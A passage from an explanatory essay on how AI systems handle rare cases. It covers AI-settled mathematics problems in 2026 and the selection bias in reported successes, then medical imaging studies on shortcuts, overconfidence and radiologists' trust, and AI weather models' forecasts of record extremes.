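Each of the usual remedies works for a different kind of rare case. Retrieval means searching for relevant documents and adding them to the model's input, and it works on facts that someone has written down. Kandpal and colleagues tried it with a basic keyword search that added three Wikipedia paragraphs to each question. Accuracy rose at every level of frequency, and most on rare facts. When they supplied the right paragraph themselves, questions about the rarest facts became the easiest, as they were for people. The search was a little less reliable on rare facts, so accuracy still depended partly on frequency. Retrieval should also help with rare diseases that medical journals describe well.

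Running code helps a model with a 12-place cipher much more than a search does, since the difficulty lies in carrying out the steps. A program shifts letters by 12 places exactly as it shifts them by 13, whether or not the output is likely English. For this reason, McCoy and colleagues suggested adding components that run code. The model still has to write the program correctly, which is harder in a rare programming language.

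Longer reasoning helps with facts that the model has stored but can't recall directly, and with procedures that it can break into familiar steps. It can't recover a fact that the model never stored. Calderon and colleagues found that models could answer some questions after reasoning even though they apparently hadn't stored the relevant facts, but regard those answers as less reliable because many are probably educated guesses.

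None of the three reliably corrects a wrong answer to the car wash question. A model that mistakes it for an ordinary question about a short trip has no reason to search or write code, and if it reasons further, it may only defend its first answer. An outside sign that the answer is wrong would help, and mathematics is unusually good at providing one.

### Three problems that AI settled in 2026

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946 and nobody had resolved. This suggests that models don't only do well on cases resembling their training data. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a plane. A straight line of points gives n − 1 pairs, a square grid gives about 2n, and a suitably rescaled grid gives n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The C/log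 log n term shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same must be true of the extra term for any arrangement. The model proved that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014.

The proof starts from the idea behind Erdős's square grid, whose points correspond to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with larger number systems that have richer symmetries, which produce more unit distances. To show that suitable systems exist, it used tools that specialists in algebraic number theory knew well but hadn't expected to matter for a question about points on a plane.

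In July an AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn n numbers into n other numbers using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space around each point. If it is a non-zero constant, the map never sends two points that are close enough together to the same place. According to the conjecture, it then never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart they are, and another polynomial map undoes it. With three variables, this map is a counterexample:

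F(x, y, z) = ( (1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy), y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The map has Jacobian determinant −2 everywhere, yet it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check this by hand. At the second point, 1 + xy is −1/2, so the first coordinate of its image is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are zero.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao explains why a blind search would almost certainly have missed the counterexample. For a map of this size, about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish, but each of the three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to choose. Tao also gives a more natural way to derive the map. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, so there are three ways to split it into a linear factor and a quadratic. Multiplying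 the two parts therefore sends three different inputs to the same output, even though nearby inputs have different outputs. Restricting this multiplication map to the right three-dimensional slice and changing variables gives the counterexample. The conjecture is still open for two variables.

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also confirmed the example using the proof-checking program Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They record that Levent Alpöge announced the map, crediting Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, with work leading to it.

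Then in October an AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard a basic logic problem called 3-SAT is. The problem is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that they satisfy every condition on a list, where each condition mentions at most three variables. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. Better methods had cut the exponent to a fraction of n, and the hypothesis was that no method could get it below some fixed fraction. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose exponent, as a fraction of n, shrinks toward zero as n grows. The algorithm also counts the settings that work. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input, writing 14 million tokens in the process. The result has a formal proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

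### Why these problems gave way

A model can fail a question about a car wash and still settle an 80-year-old question in geometry, partly because a correct answer in mathematics can be recognised. If each of k independent attempts has a probability q of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^k. With q at 1% and k at 300, that is 95%. But this is only useful to someone who can identify a correct attempt, because an attempt picked at random still has a 1% chance of being right.

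The Jacobian counterexample fits this account best because it was hard to find but is quick to verify. The unit distance result fits less well. Its proof covers infinitely many arrangements, so outside mathematicians had to read the argument and could not just test a single arrangement. OpenAI also describes the model as general-purpose, without a special system for searching through proof strategies. Checking a finished proof explains why people can trust it, but not how the model found it. Checking may matter more during training, since developers can reward correct reasoning only where they can recognise it.

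Being able to make many attempts helps. Anthropic describes in detail one such effort, in which an unreleased Claude model looked for results about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers. The model tried 650 ideas and none worked. When prompted to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands in total, and it found a new lower bound. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman gives persistence as one advantage of AI, which can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians". However, the formula assumes that attempts are independent, so a model that starts from the same wrong assumption every time gains little from repeated attempts.

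The third part of the explanation is that a problem can be absent from the training data while the methods for solving it are common there. Number theorists had written for years about the tools used in the unit distance proof. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". The same kind of carry-over, on a far smaller scale, makes a rare verb easy if it conjugates like a thousand others. This explanation is hard to refute because most proofs by people also recombine known methods.

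Imitation of the majority view can't explain the result, because most mathematicians thought Erdős was right and the model's training text presumably leaned that way. The usual answer prevailed on the car wash question but not here, perhaps because here it would have required a long proof, and no correct proof of it exists.

### When someone chooses the problems in advance

All three results are successes that somebody announced. OpenAI found the unit distance proof while testing its model on a collection of Erdős problems, and the announcement doesn't give the size of the collection. Reviews of published work also favor successes, since researchers rarely write papers about problems on which they got nowhere. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) found 717 records of named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI. The papers reported full solutions for 510 of them, but this doesn't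 mean that AI solves 71% of open problems.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) avoided this in *FrontierMath Erdős* by setting the list of problems in advance. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures for their interest and difficulty. Five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove it in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures (3%), and the other four models solved none.

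Adamczewski and Bloom also describe two other sets of problems whose failures are on record.

| Problems | How people chose them | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Open problems in papers that used AI | Authors decided what to publish | 510 of 717 |
| First Proof, second round | Mathematicians had solved them but not published the proofs | 7 of 10 |
| Erdős problem statements in a public library | Volunteers had already translated them into Lean | 9 of 353 |
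| *FrontierMath Erdős* | An expert picked the most interesting and difficult | 2 of 68 |

The last row probably understates what AI can do. A model might find a correct argument but reach the spending limit before finishing the translation into Lean, particularly if Lean's library lacks standard results that the argument needs. Also, other AI systems had already solved some of the famous Erdős problems, so Bloom was choosing from what remained.

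Even so, a mechanical check and many attempts are not enough for success. The models in *FrontierMath Erdős* could run Lean as often as their budgets allowed, yet 66 of the 68 conjectures remained unsolved. A mechanical check is not always necessary either. In First Proof, expert referees graded proofs written in ordinary language, and the four AI systems' proofs earned at least one passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems. None of the ten had a published proof to copy, but mathematicians had found short proofs of all of them. The low scores on the Erdős problems therefore probably reflect difficulty more than newness.

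Some problems are also less new than they look. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" on Bloom's website roughly means that at least one mathematician looked for a published solution and didn't find one. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) tallied a public register of AI work on these problems. The register lists 57 results that AI reached largely alone and for which nobody has found comparable earlier work. For another 24, someone later found comparable work, so about 30% of the solutions that first seemed new had a counterpart in the literature. The register also lists 116 collaborations in which people played a significant part. The overlap with earlier work casts little doubt on the three famous results, because specialists had followed those problems closely for years.

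A 3% success rate can be very useful here. Without AI, the success rate on these conjectures is close to zero, since many have been open for decades. GPT-6 Astra's 68 attempts cost at most $20,400, or about $10,000 for each conjecture it settled, and Lean rejected the failures, so no expert had to read them. A support assistant that was right 3% of the time would be worthless, because the agent would have to work out the answer anyway to know which suggestions to ignore.

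## Medical images: routine screening, unusual findings and new hospitals

No program can check a radiologist's reading of a scan the way Lean can check a proof. If the radiologist misses a tumour, nobody may notice until the patient finds a lump a year later. The most useful studies of AI in medical imaging therefore follow patients for years, as a Swedish trial of breast screening has done.

### Breast screening, a routine task where AI helps

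In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compared this practice with one in which an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two read it. The system also marked suspicious areas on the image, as Lund University explains. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the researchers randomly assigned the 105,915 women in the analysis to one practice or the other between April 2021 and December 2022.

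Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that in a screening trial, radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared, so AI did not increase the rate of false alarms. Interim results had shown that radiologists using AI had 44% less reading work, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial.

The trial's main question was about interval cancers, which Gommers and colleagues define as cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI, 12% lower than the 1.76 without it. That is about 82 women compared with 93, a gap that chance alone often produces. The researchers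 showed, as they had set out to, that AI wasn't worse by more than a fixed margin, but whether it prevents interval cancers is still unknown.

The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, since the 80.5% is a share of all cancers found either at screening or as interval cancers. AI therefore added about 1.4 detections per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only 0.2. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours, so most of the extra tumours found with AI probably wouldn't have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early will help some women, but others may be treated for a tumour that would never have harmed them. Encouragingly, the AI group had fewer interval cancers with unfavourable characteristics, according to the abstract reproduced by the French Institut national du cancer.

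Breast cancer is rare in screening, with seven or eight cases per 1,000 women screened. But developers can collect cases from many years of screening and train a model on more of them than any radiologist will see in a career. The gain was also larger where radiologists did worse on their own. In women with extremely dense breasts, detection rose from 60% to 71.1%.

### Pneumonia at another hospital

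Even images of a common disease can differ from a model's training data when they come from a new hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained models to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They then tested the models on new patients from the same hospital, from the other hospital and from a hospital network in Indiana.

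The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a system gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect system scores 1. The NIH network scored 0.750 at NIH and 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai network scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.717 at NIH. Neither network did significantly worse in Indiana, but there were only 39 pneumonia cases there, so a moderate drop would have been hard to detect.

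A network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their pooled patients, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of Mount Sinai X-rays and 1% of NIH X-rays. Because of this difference, ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, without examining the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data.

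Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it correctly identified 99.95% of those from NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

They then tested whether networks trained to detect pneumonia would use such clues. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

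| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored on images from the hospitals it was trained on, and the worse it scored on images from other hospitals. The same happened when NIH had the higher rate of the diagnosis. This is good evidence that the networks were using the hospital as a shortcut.

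Much of the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana comes from the inflated first figure. Of the three networks trained on the full data, the pooled one still scored highest in Indiana, so it would have been the best choice for a hospital there.

Newer models seem to lose less accuracy at new hospitals. *Pillar-0* (2025) reports an average AUC of 0.864 on abdominal CT scans from the developers' own test set and 0.822 on scans from Stanford. In September 2026, Alibaba's research arm and a Zhejiang University hospital published *RADAR*, which describes a model trained on more than 400,000 abdominal CT scans and doctors' reports on them. Its average AUC was 0.913 on the home hospital's patients and about 0.895 at eight outside centres, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026). On emergency scans, it scored 0.904 for 17 common acute conditions.

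The outside centres covered between 68 and 136 of the model's 146 conditions, so the home and outside averages aren't quite comparable. RADAR's design addresses the problem that Zech and colleagues found. One of the developers told 新智元 that models given a whole abdomen easily learn shortcuts. RADAR first separates the organs, then matches each one to the sentences about it in the report, much as a radiologist reads a scan organ by organ.

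### Collapsed lungs without a chest drain

Testing at other hospitals won't expose a shortcut that works at all of them. Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air. The drain shows up clearly on an X-ray, so a network can learn to detect it instead of the collapsed lung. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the same NIH X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the collapsed lungs that the network had missed and found that many had no drain.

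The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether the patient had a drain. The network had an AUC of 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on those without, but the overall AUC of 0.87 hid this difference because 80% of the cases had a drain. Cases without a drain are less common in the archive, but they are the usual kind in an emergency department, where patients arrive untreated, and they are the ones that can be fatal.

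Oakden-Rayner and colleagues looked for similar hidden subgroups in two other sets of X-rays. In the table, sensitivity is the share of fractures that the network found.

| Task | Subgroup | Share of positive cases | Subgroup result | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | No drain | 20% | AUC 0.77 | AUC 0.87 |
| Hip fracture | Subtle fracture | 6% | Sensitivity 90.0% | Sensitivity 98.1% |
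| Hip fracture | Cervical (neck of the thigh bone) | 13% | Sensitivity 91.1% | Sensitivity 98.1% |
| Abnormal limb X-ray | Metal hardware | 11% | AUC 0.98 | AUC 0.91 |
| Abnormal limb X-ray | Worn joints | 43% | AUC 0.76 | AUC 0.91 |

The hip fracture results fit the idea that rare kinds are harder to detect. The network missed about 12 of 643 fractures, including four of the 38 subtle ones. But in the limb X-rays, metal plates and screws were the rarest of the labelled abnormalities and the easiest to detect, because they are so conspicuous. Worn joints were the most common and the hardest to detect. Their signs are faint, and the training labels marked only 60% of them as abnormal, perhaps because radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports.

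Hospitals can look for weak subgroups by labelling every subtype in advance or by reviewing the network's mistakes, but both take a lot of a radiologist's time. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried a less laborious, automatic method, which clusters test images that the network represents similarly. It found one cluster in which 84% of collapsed lungs had a drain and another, where the network made more errors, in which 17% did. It found nothing useful on the limb X-rays.

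The problem persists seven years later. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) explains that the standard remedy is to train for the best result on the worst-performing group instead of the best average. That requires developers to know which group each image belongs to, and hospital records often don't contain the relevant detail. For example, hospital staff don't record the absence of a drain unless someone has thought to ask for it. An average over 146 conditions, like RADAR's, can also hide poor performance on a subgroup.

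### Hard images for general-purpose chatbots

All these systems learned from large collections of medical images, but doctors and patients also show scans to ordinary chatbots. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, gave five of these chatbots 50 difficult images and asked for one diagnosis per image. Four qualified radiologists averaged 83% accuracy and four trainees 45%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest among the models, at 30%, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored lowest, at 1%.

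The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, so the 30% figure doesn't measure how often a chatbot reads an ordinary scan correctly. Two experienced radiologists selected the cases from colleagues' submissions, keeping only kinds of case that both had encountered in the previous five years. Not all were rare. One was acute appendicitis, among the most common surgical emergencies. GPT-5 considered two other bowel conditions and wrongly chose one of them. It first had trouble locating the appendix, a visual problem that has little to do with how often appendicitis appears in medical text.

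That weakness had shrunk two months later, when *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's new model on the same 50 images. The model located the appendix, ruled out the alternatives and got the diagnosis right. It scored 51% overall, and averaged 57% when set to reason for longer.

The second version of the test, from 2026, has 200 cases and takes confidence into account. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Someone who answers every case with certainty and gets half of them right scores zero. If they had answered "I don't know" on the cases they got wrong, they would have scored 1,000 of the 2,000 points.

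Radiologists scored 988.7 and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists. Several models would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer more often, and models trained specifically for medicine were among the worst in this respect.

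The gap on hard images is now largely in confidence rather than accuracy. This is a serious obstacle for a hospital that wants to automate the easy scans and send the rest to people, because the system has to be able to tell easy scans from hard ones. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at handing over uncertain cases, although it did not lead on accuracy or the main score.

### What radiologists do with a flag

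Most hospitals that use AI leave the diagnosis to a radiologist, so the effect on patients depends on when the radiologist follows the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied this for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The study tracked 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists in one American hospital system, which introduced the AI at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and highlights the suspicious area.

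Radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's flags and 97% of its all-clears. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept all-clears more readily, but much of the gap arises because the AI gave far fewer flags than all-clears. Out of every 1,000 scans read with the AI available, both the AI and the radiologist found a clot in 89, and neither did in 878. Only the AI found a clot in 17 scans, and only the radiologist did in 16. The two kinds of disagreement were about equally common, but they made up a much larger share of the 106 flags than of the almost 900 all-clears. Radiologists who never looked at the AI's output could have produced much the same percentages.

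Radiologists rejected 30% of the flags in the first year but only 12% by the second. They may have learned from experience that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking so carefully, which would be automation bias. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider both explanations but can't tell them apart with these data.

Suppose 85 of every 100 flags are real clots. A radiologist who rejects 30 flags must be dismissing at least 15 real clots, so rejecting fewer would probably help patients. But a radiologist who rejects only 12 must be accepting at least three false alarms, and those patients may get blood thinners they don't need, which can cause bleeding. Growing agreement with the flags therefore helps patients only when the flags that radiologists used to reject were correct.

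A radiologist who has seen an AI system correctly flag hundreds of scans has mostly seen it work on ordinary ones, so that record is weak evidence about how it will do on a scan with an odd artefact or unfamiliar anatomy. The radiologist can easily trust it on those scans anyway. A hospital could check for this by measuring how often radiologists agree with the system, separately for typical and atypical scans, and having a panel of experts decide who was right.

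The study's follow-up scans are only weak evidence of whether the radiologists or the AI were right. Among patients who were scanned again within 30 days after a radiologist had rejected a flag, radiologist and AI agreed that the second scan showed a clot in 31% of cases, which the published percentages suggest is about eight patients out of 26. Some of them may have developed a clot after the first scan, and patients were more likely to return if their doctors were still worried. Across the hospital system, the share of scans with a diagnosed clot stayed at about 10% and death rates hardly changed, so there is no sign of a large benefit or a large harm.

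Individual radiologists also differed widely from these averages. By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected almost no flags. The 5% who disagreed most rejected at least 65% of flags at first and 30% in the second year, but were back up to about 50% by the fifth. Radiologists who most often inspected the AI's evidence rejected about as many flags as those who mostly ignored it.

Controlled experiments can answer questions that hospital records can't, because the researchers know which suggestions are wrong. Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital and colleagues ran one with chest images and language models that gave reasons for their suggestions. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, better reasons made readers more likely to accept correct advice, but could also lead them to rely on incorrect advice. Expertise gave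 some protection against this, which is a concern for rare cases because most readers have little expertise in them.

Radiologists can also trust AI too little. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and others in which 227 radiologists underweighted the AI's predictions when reading chest X-rays. Too much trust and too little can occur in the same hospital, so a general instruction to trust the AI more, or less, would correct one error and worsen the other.

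### Skill after the AI is switched off

Long use of AI may also make doctors worse at working without it, which would lower the unaided baseline. A 2025 Polish study looked at doctors who regularly used AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. The Decoder reports that their detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

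That is a loss of about a fifth, but the study was observational. Nobody assigned doctors at random to use AI or go without, so a change in the patients or workload could account for some of the fall. A lower rate without AI harms patients only when the AI doesn't catch what the doctor misses, either because the equipment has failed or because the AI overlooks a kind of growth that the doctor has stopped searching for.

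Customer support agents showed the opposite pattern. When their assistant broke down, they still worked faster than they had before they got it. One possible reason is that the assistant gave them whole answers to remember, whereas a marker showing doctors where to look in one image teaches them little about where to look in later ones.

AI can also raise doctors' performance without improving their own skills. In RADAR's reader test, 26 radiologists read scans from 300 patients. With AI, they detected about 10% more of the disease and took 30.7% less time, according to *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻. In some parts of the test, it reports, juniors using AI detected more than senior colleagues. Xiao Wenbo, who heads radiology at the hospital that helped develop the model, told 新智元 that young doctors go back to a junior's level once the AI is gone.

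Xiao would have doctors read each scan alone first, then compare their reading with the AI's and find out why they missed anything it caught. This would give junior doctors practice and make them less likely to follow a wrong suggestion. It would also use up much of the 30.7% saving, which matters because Xiao's department handles four to five thousand CT scans a day.

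## Weather forecasts: can a model predict a record it has never seen?

Anyone can check a weather forecast on the day it covers, whereas a hospital may wait two years to learn which cancers its screening missed. Record-breaking weather is also an unusually clear kind of rare case. When a town breaks its July heat record, a model trained on the archive has no example of a July day that hot in that town. In 2026, researchers who tested AI models on record-breaking weather reached opposite conclusions, largely because they scored the forecasts differently.

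To make a physics-based forecast, a computer divides the atmosphere into a grid, starts from the best estimate of current temperature, pressure, wind and humidity, and uses the equations of physics to calculate the state a short time later. It repeats this step until it reaches the day in question. Researchers usually treat the system at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) as the standard to beat. It produces HRES, a single run on a fine grid, and an ensemble of 50 runs, called members, that start from slightly different conditions to show a range of possible outcomes.

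AI weather models learn from examples to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, and repeating that step produces a forecast for later days. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather, typically using the years from 1979 to about 2017. They run thousands of times faster than physics-based models and are now often more accurate on average. But the patterns they learn from past weather are not guaranteed to hold when weather breaks a historical record, whereas the equations of motion that physics-based models use still apply.

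### Deleting the strongest storms

The cleanest way to test whether a model can forecast something stronger than its training examples is to train it without the strong ones. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with the AI model FourCastNet. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but missing from the historical record.

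The lower the air pressure at a tropical cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm. The researchers deleted every training example in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), a quarter of the data. This removed roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5, the top of the hurricane scale. For comparison, they trained one version of the model on all the data and another with a random quarter deleted but all the strong storms kept. They trained each version five times from different random starting points, then tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

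One of these was Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day. The two versions with strong storms in their training data forecast this strengthening about a day late, but nearly all their runs reached Category 5, which the study defined as a pressure below 970 hPa. The version without strong storms forecast that Lee would weaken, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. The results for the other storms were similar. If this version's forecast began while the storm was weak, strengthening slowed sharply near 988 hPa, the edge of its training data. If the forecast began when the storm was past that edge, the model forecast a weaker storm.

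The version trained without strong storms predicted ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones as well as the other versions did, so nothing else about its forecasts would have warned a user.

The model's training data did contain pressures below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics. Those storms draw their energy mainly from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones run on heat released by condensing water, and training on the former apparently didn't help the model forecast the latter. Strong tropical cyclones in another ocean did help. When the researchers deleted strong storms only from the western Pacific, or only from the North Atlantic, the model forecast that Category 5 storms there would strengthen, and many of the forecast storms reached pressures well below 970 hPa. In the western Pacific, it matched the fully trained version on 3 of 13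 storms and did worse on the rest.

The same carry-over appeared in forecasts of a real flood in Dubai in April 2024. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 60 mm of rain fell around the city in 12 hours, when the most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Five days ahead, two AI models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, both forecast more than 50 mm. The rain was unprecedented in Dubai, but similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere had brought as much or more.

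To test whether GraphCast relied on those storms, the researchers trained it further on data in which they had capped the rainfall from similar storms outside Dubai at 30 mm. Its forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm. This is weaker evidence than the deletion experiment, because capping replaces true examples with false ones, in which a very wet storm drops only 30 mm. Even a model that could extrapolate might learn from them not to.

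GraphCast also had trouble with rain that was rare but present in its training data. It forecast peaks of 30 to 60 mm for five storms that each brought 90 mm or more, although the training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. Some of that shortfall probably comes from the model's tendency to smooth out small, intense features rather than from having too few examples.

### Hundreds of thousands of broken records

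Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested existing models on a much larger set of cases. For every grid cell on land outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they found the highest temperature in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Any higher value in 2020 counted as a heat record, and they defined cold and wind records the same way. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave can produce many heat records because it covers many neighbouring cells.

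The researchers compared HRES with three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. The AI models were mostly more accurate over all days, but HRES had smaller errors for record heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time (the time between issuing a forecast and the weather it describes). The AI models' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and they predicted fewer records than occurred. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if the forecasts had a soft upper limit.

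Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI weather models have a structural problem with extrapolation. Two papers from October 2026 dispute this: *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues) and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues). Both point out that GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each predict a single temperature for a given place and time, and that their training makes this prediction an average.

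### Why a good average misses records

Suppose that, on everything anyone can know today, Thursday has a 30% chance of reaching 44 °C and a 70% chance of reaching 38 °C. The record is 42 °C. A forecaster has to name one temperature, f, and the penalty is the square of the error, which is how developers usually train such models. The expected penalty is

0.3(44 − f)² + 0.7(38 − f)²

and it is smallest at f = 0.3 × 44 + 0.7 × 38 = 39.8. So the best answer is 39.8 °C, which is below the record, even though the forecaster knows the odds exactly. Over 100 such days there would be about 30 records and not one forecast of a record. An AI model can therefore forecast too few records without having any trouble extrapolating.

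The table compares this forecaster with two others over those 100 days.

| Forecast | Records forecast | Mean squared error, all days | Mean squared error, the 30 record days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39.8 °C every day | 0 | 7.6 | 17.6 |
| 44 °C every day | 100 | 25.2 | 0 |
| 44 °C on 30 days chosen at random, 38 °C on the rest | 30 | 15.1 | 25.2 |

Anyone who looked only at the record days would choose the forecaster who predicts 44 °C every day, even though that forecaster is the worst of the three overall. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows the same thing in a simulation that adds 2.5 to every value of a perfect forecast. This raised the mean squared error from 0.67 to 6.96 over all cases, but lowered it from 2.12 to 1.61 on the highest 5% of outcomes.

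Selecting extreme outcomes can also produce an error that grows with the margin. An ideal average forecast balances the possible high outcomes against the low ones. If someone discards every outcome below a threshold, the mean of the rest is higher than the forecast. Raising the threshold raises that mean or leaves it unchanged, while the forecast stays the same. Van Velthoven and colleagues give a short proof of this, so the growing error that Zhang and colleagues found doesn't by itself show that the models have an upper limit.

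This argument explains the low forecasts better than it explains why HRES won. HRES is a single run, so it resembles one possible outcome more than an average. The last row of the table describes a forecaster like this who knows the same odds, and whose errors on record days are larger than those of the forecaster who gives the average. If HRES had no better information than the AI models and no tendency to forecast too warm, it should have lost on the records too. Its advantage was also largest at short lead times, when possible outcomes have had little time to spread apart and an average should be close to all of them, so something besides averaging must have helped HRES.

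### Two versions of the past

One possible explanation is the data used as the truth. No thermometer measures the temperature of a whole grid cell, so researchers use estimates that combine observations with a physics-based model. Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and scored the main AI models against ERA5, the data those models were trained on, and HRES against ECMWF's own analysis, the estimate HRES starts its forecasts from.

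Van Velthoven and colleagues revisited the 2020 forecasts on a coarser grid and scored every model against the same data, first ERA5 and then ECMWF's analysis. The table gives typical (root mean square) errors for forecasts made two days ahead, on the records in ERA5.

| Model | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against ECMWF's analysis | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against ECMWF's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
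| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

HRES ranks last on heat with one reference and first with the other, though nothing else changes. It ranks first on wind with both, so the claim that these AI models underestimate record winds is better supported than the claim about heat.

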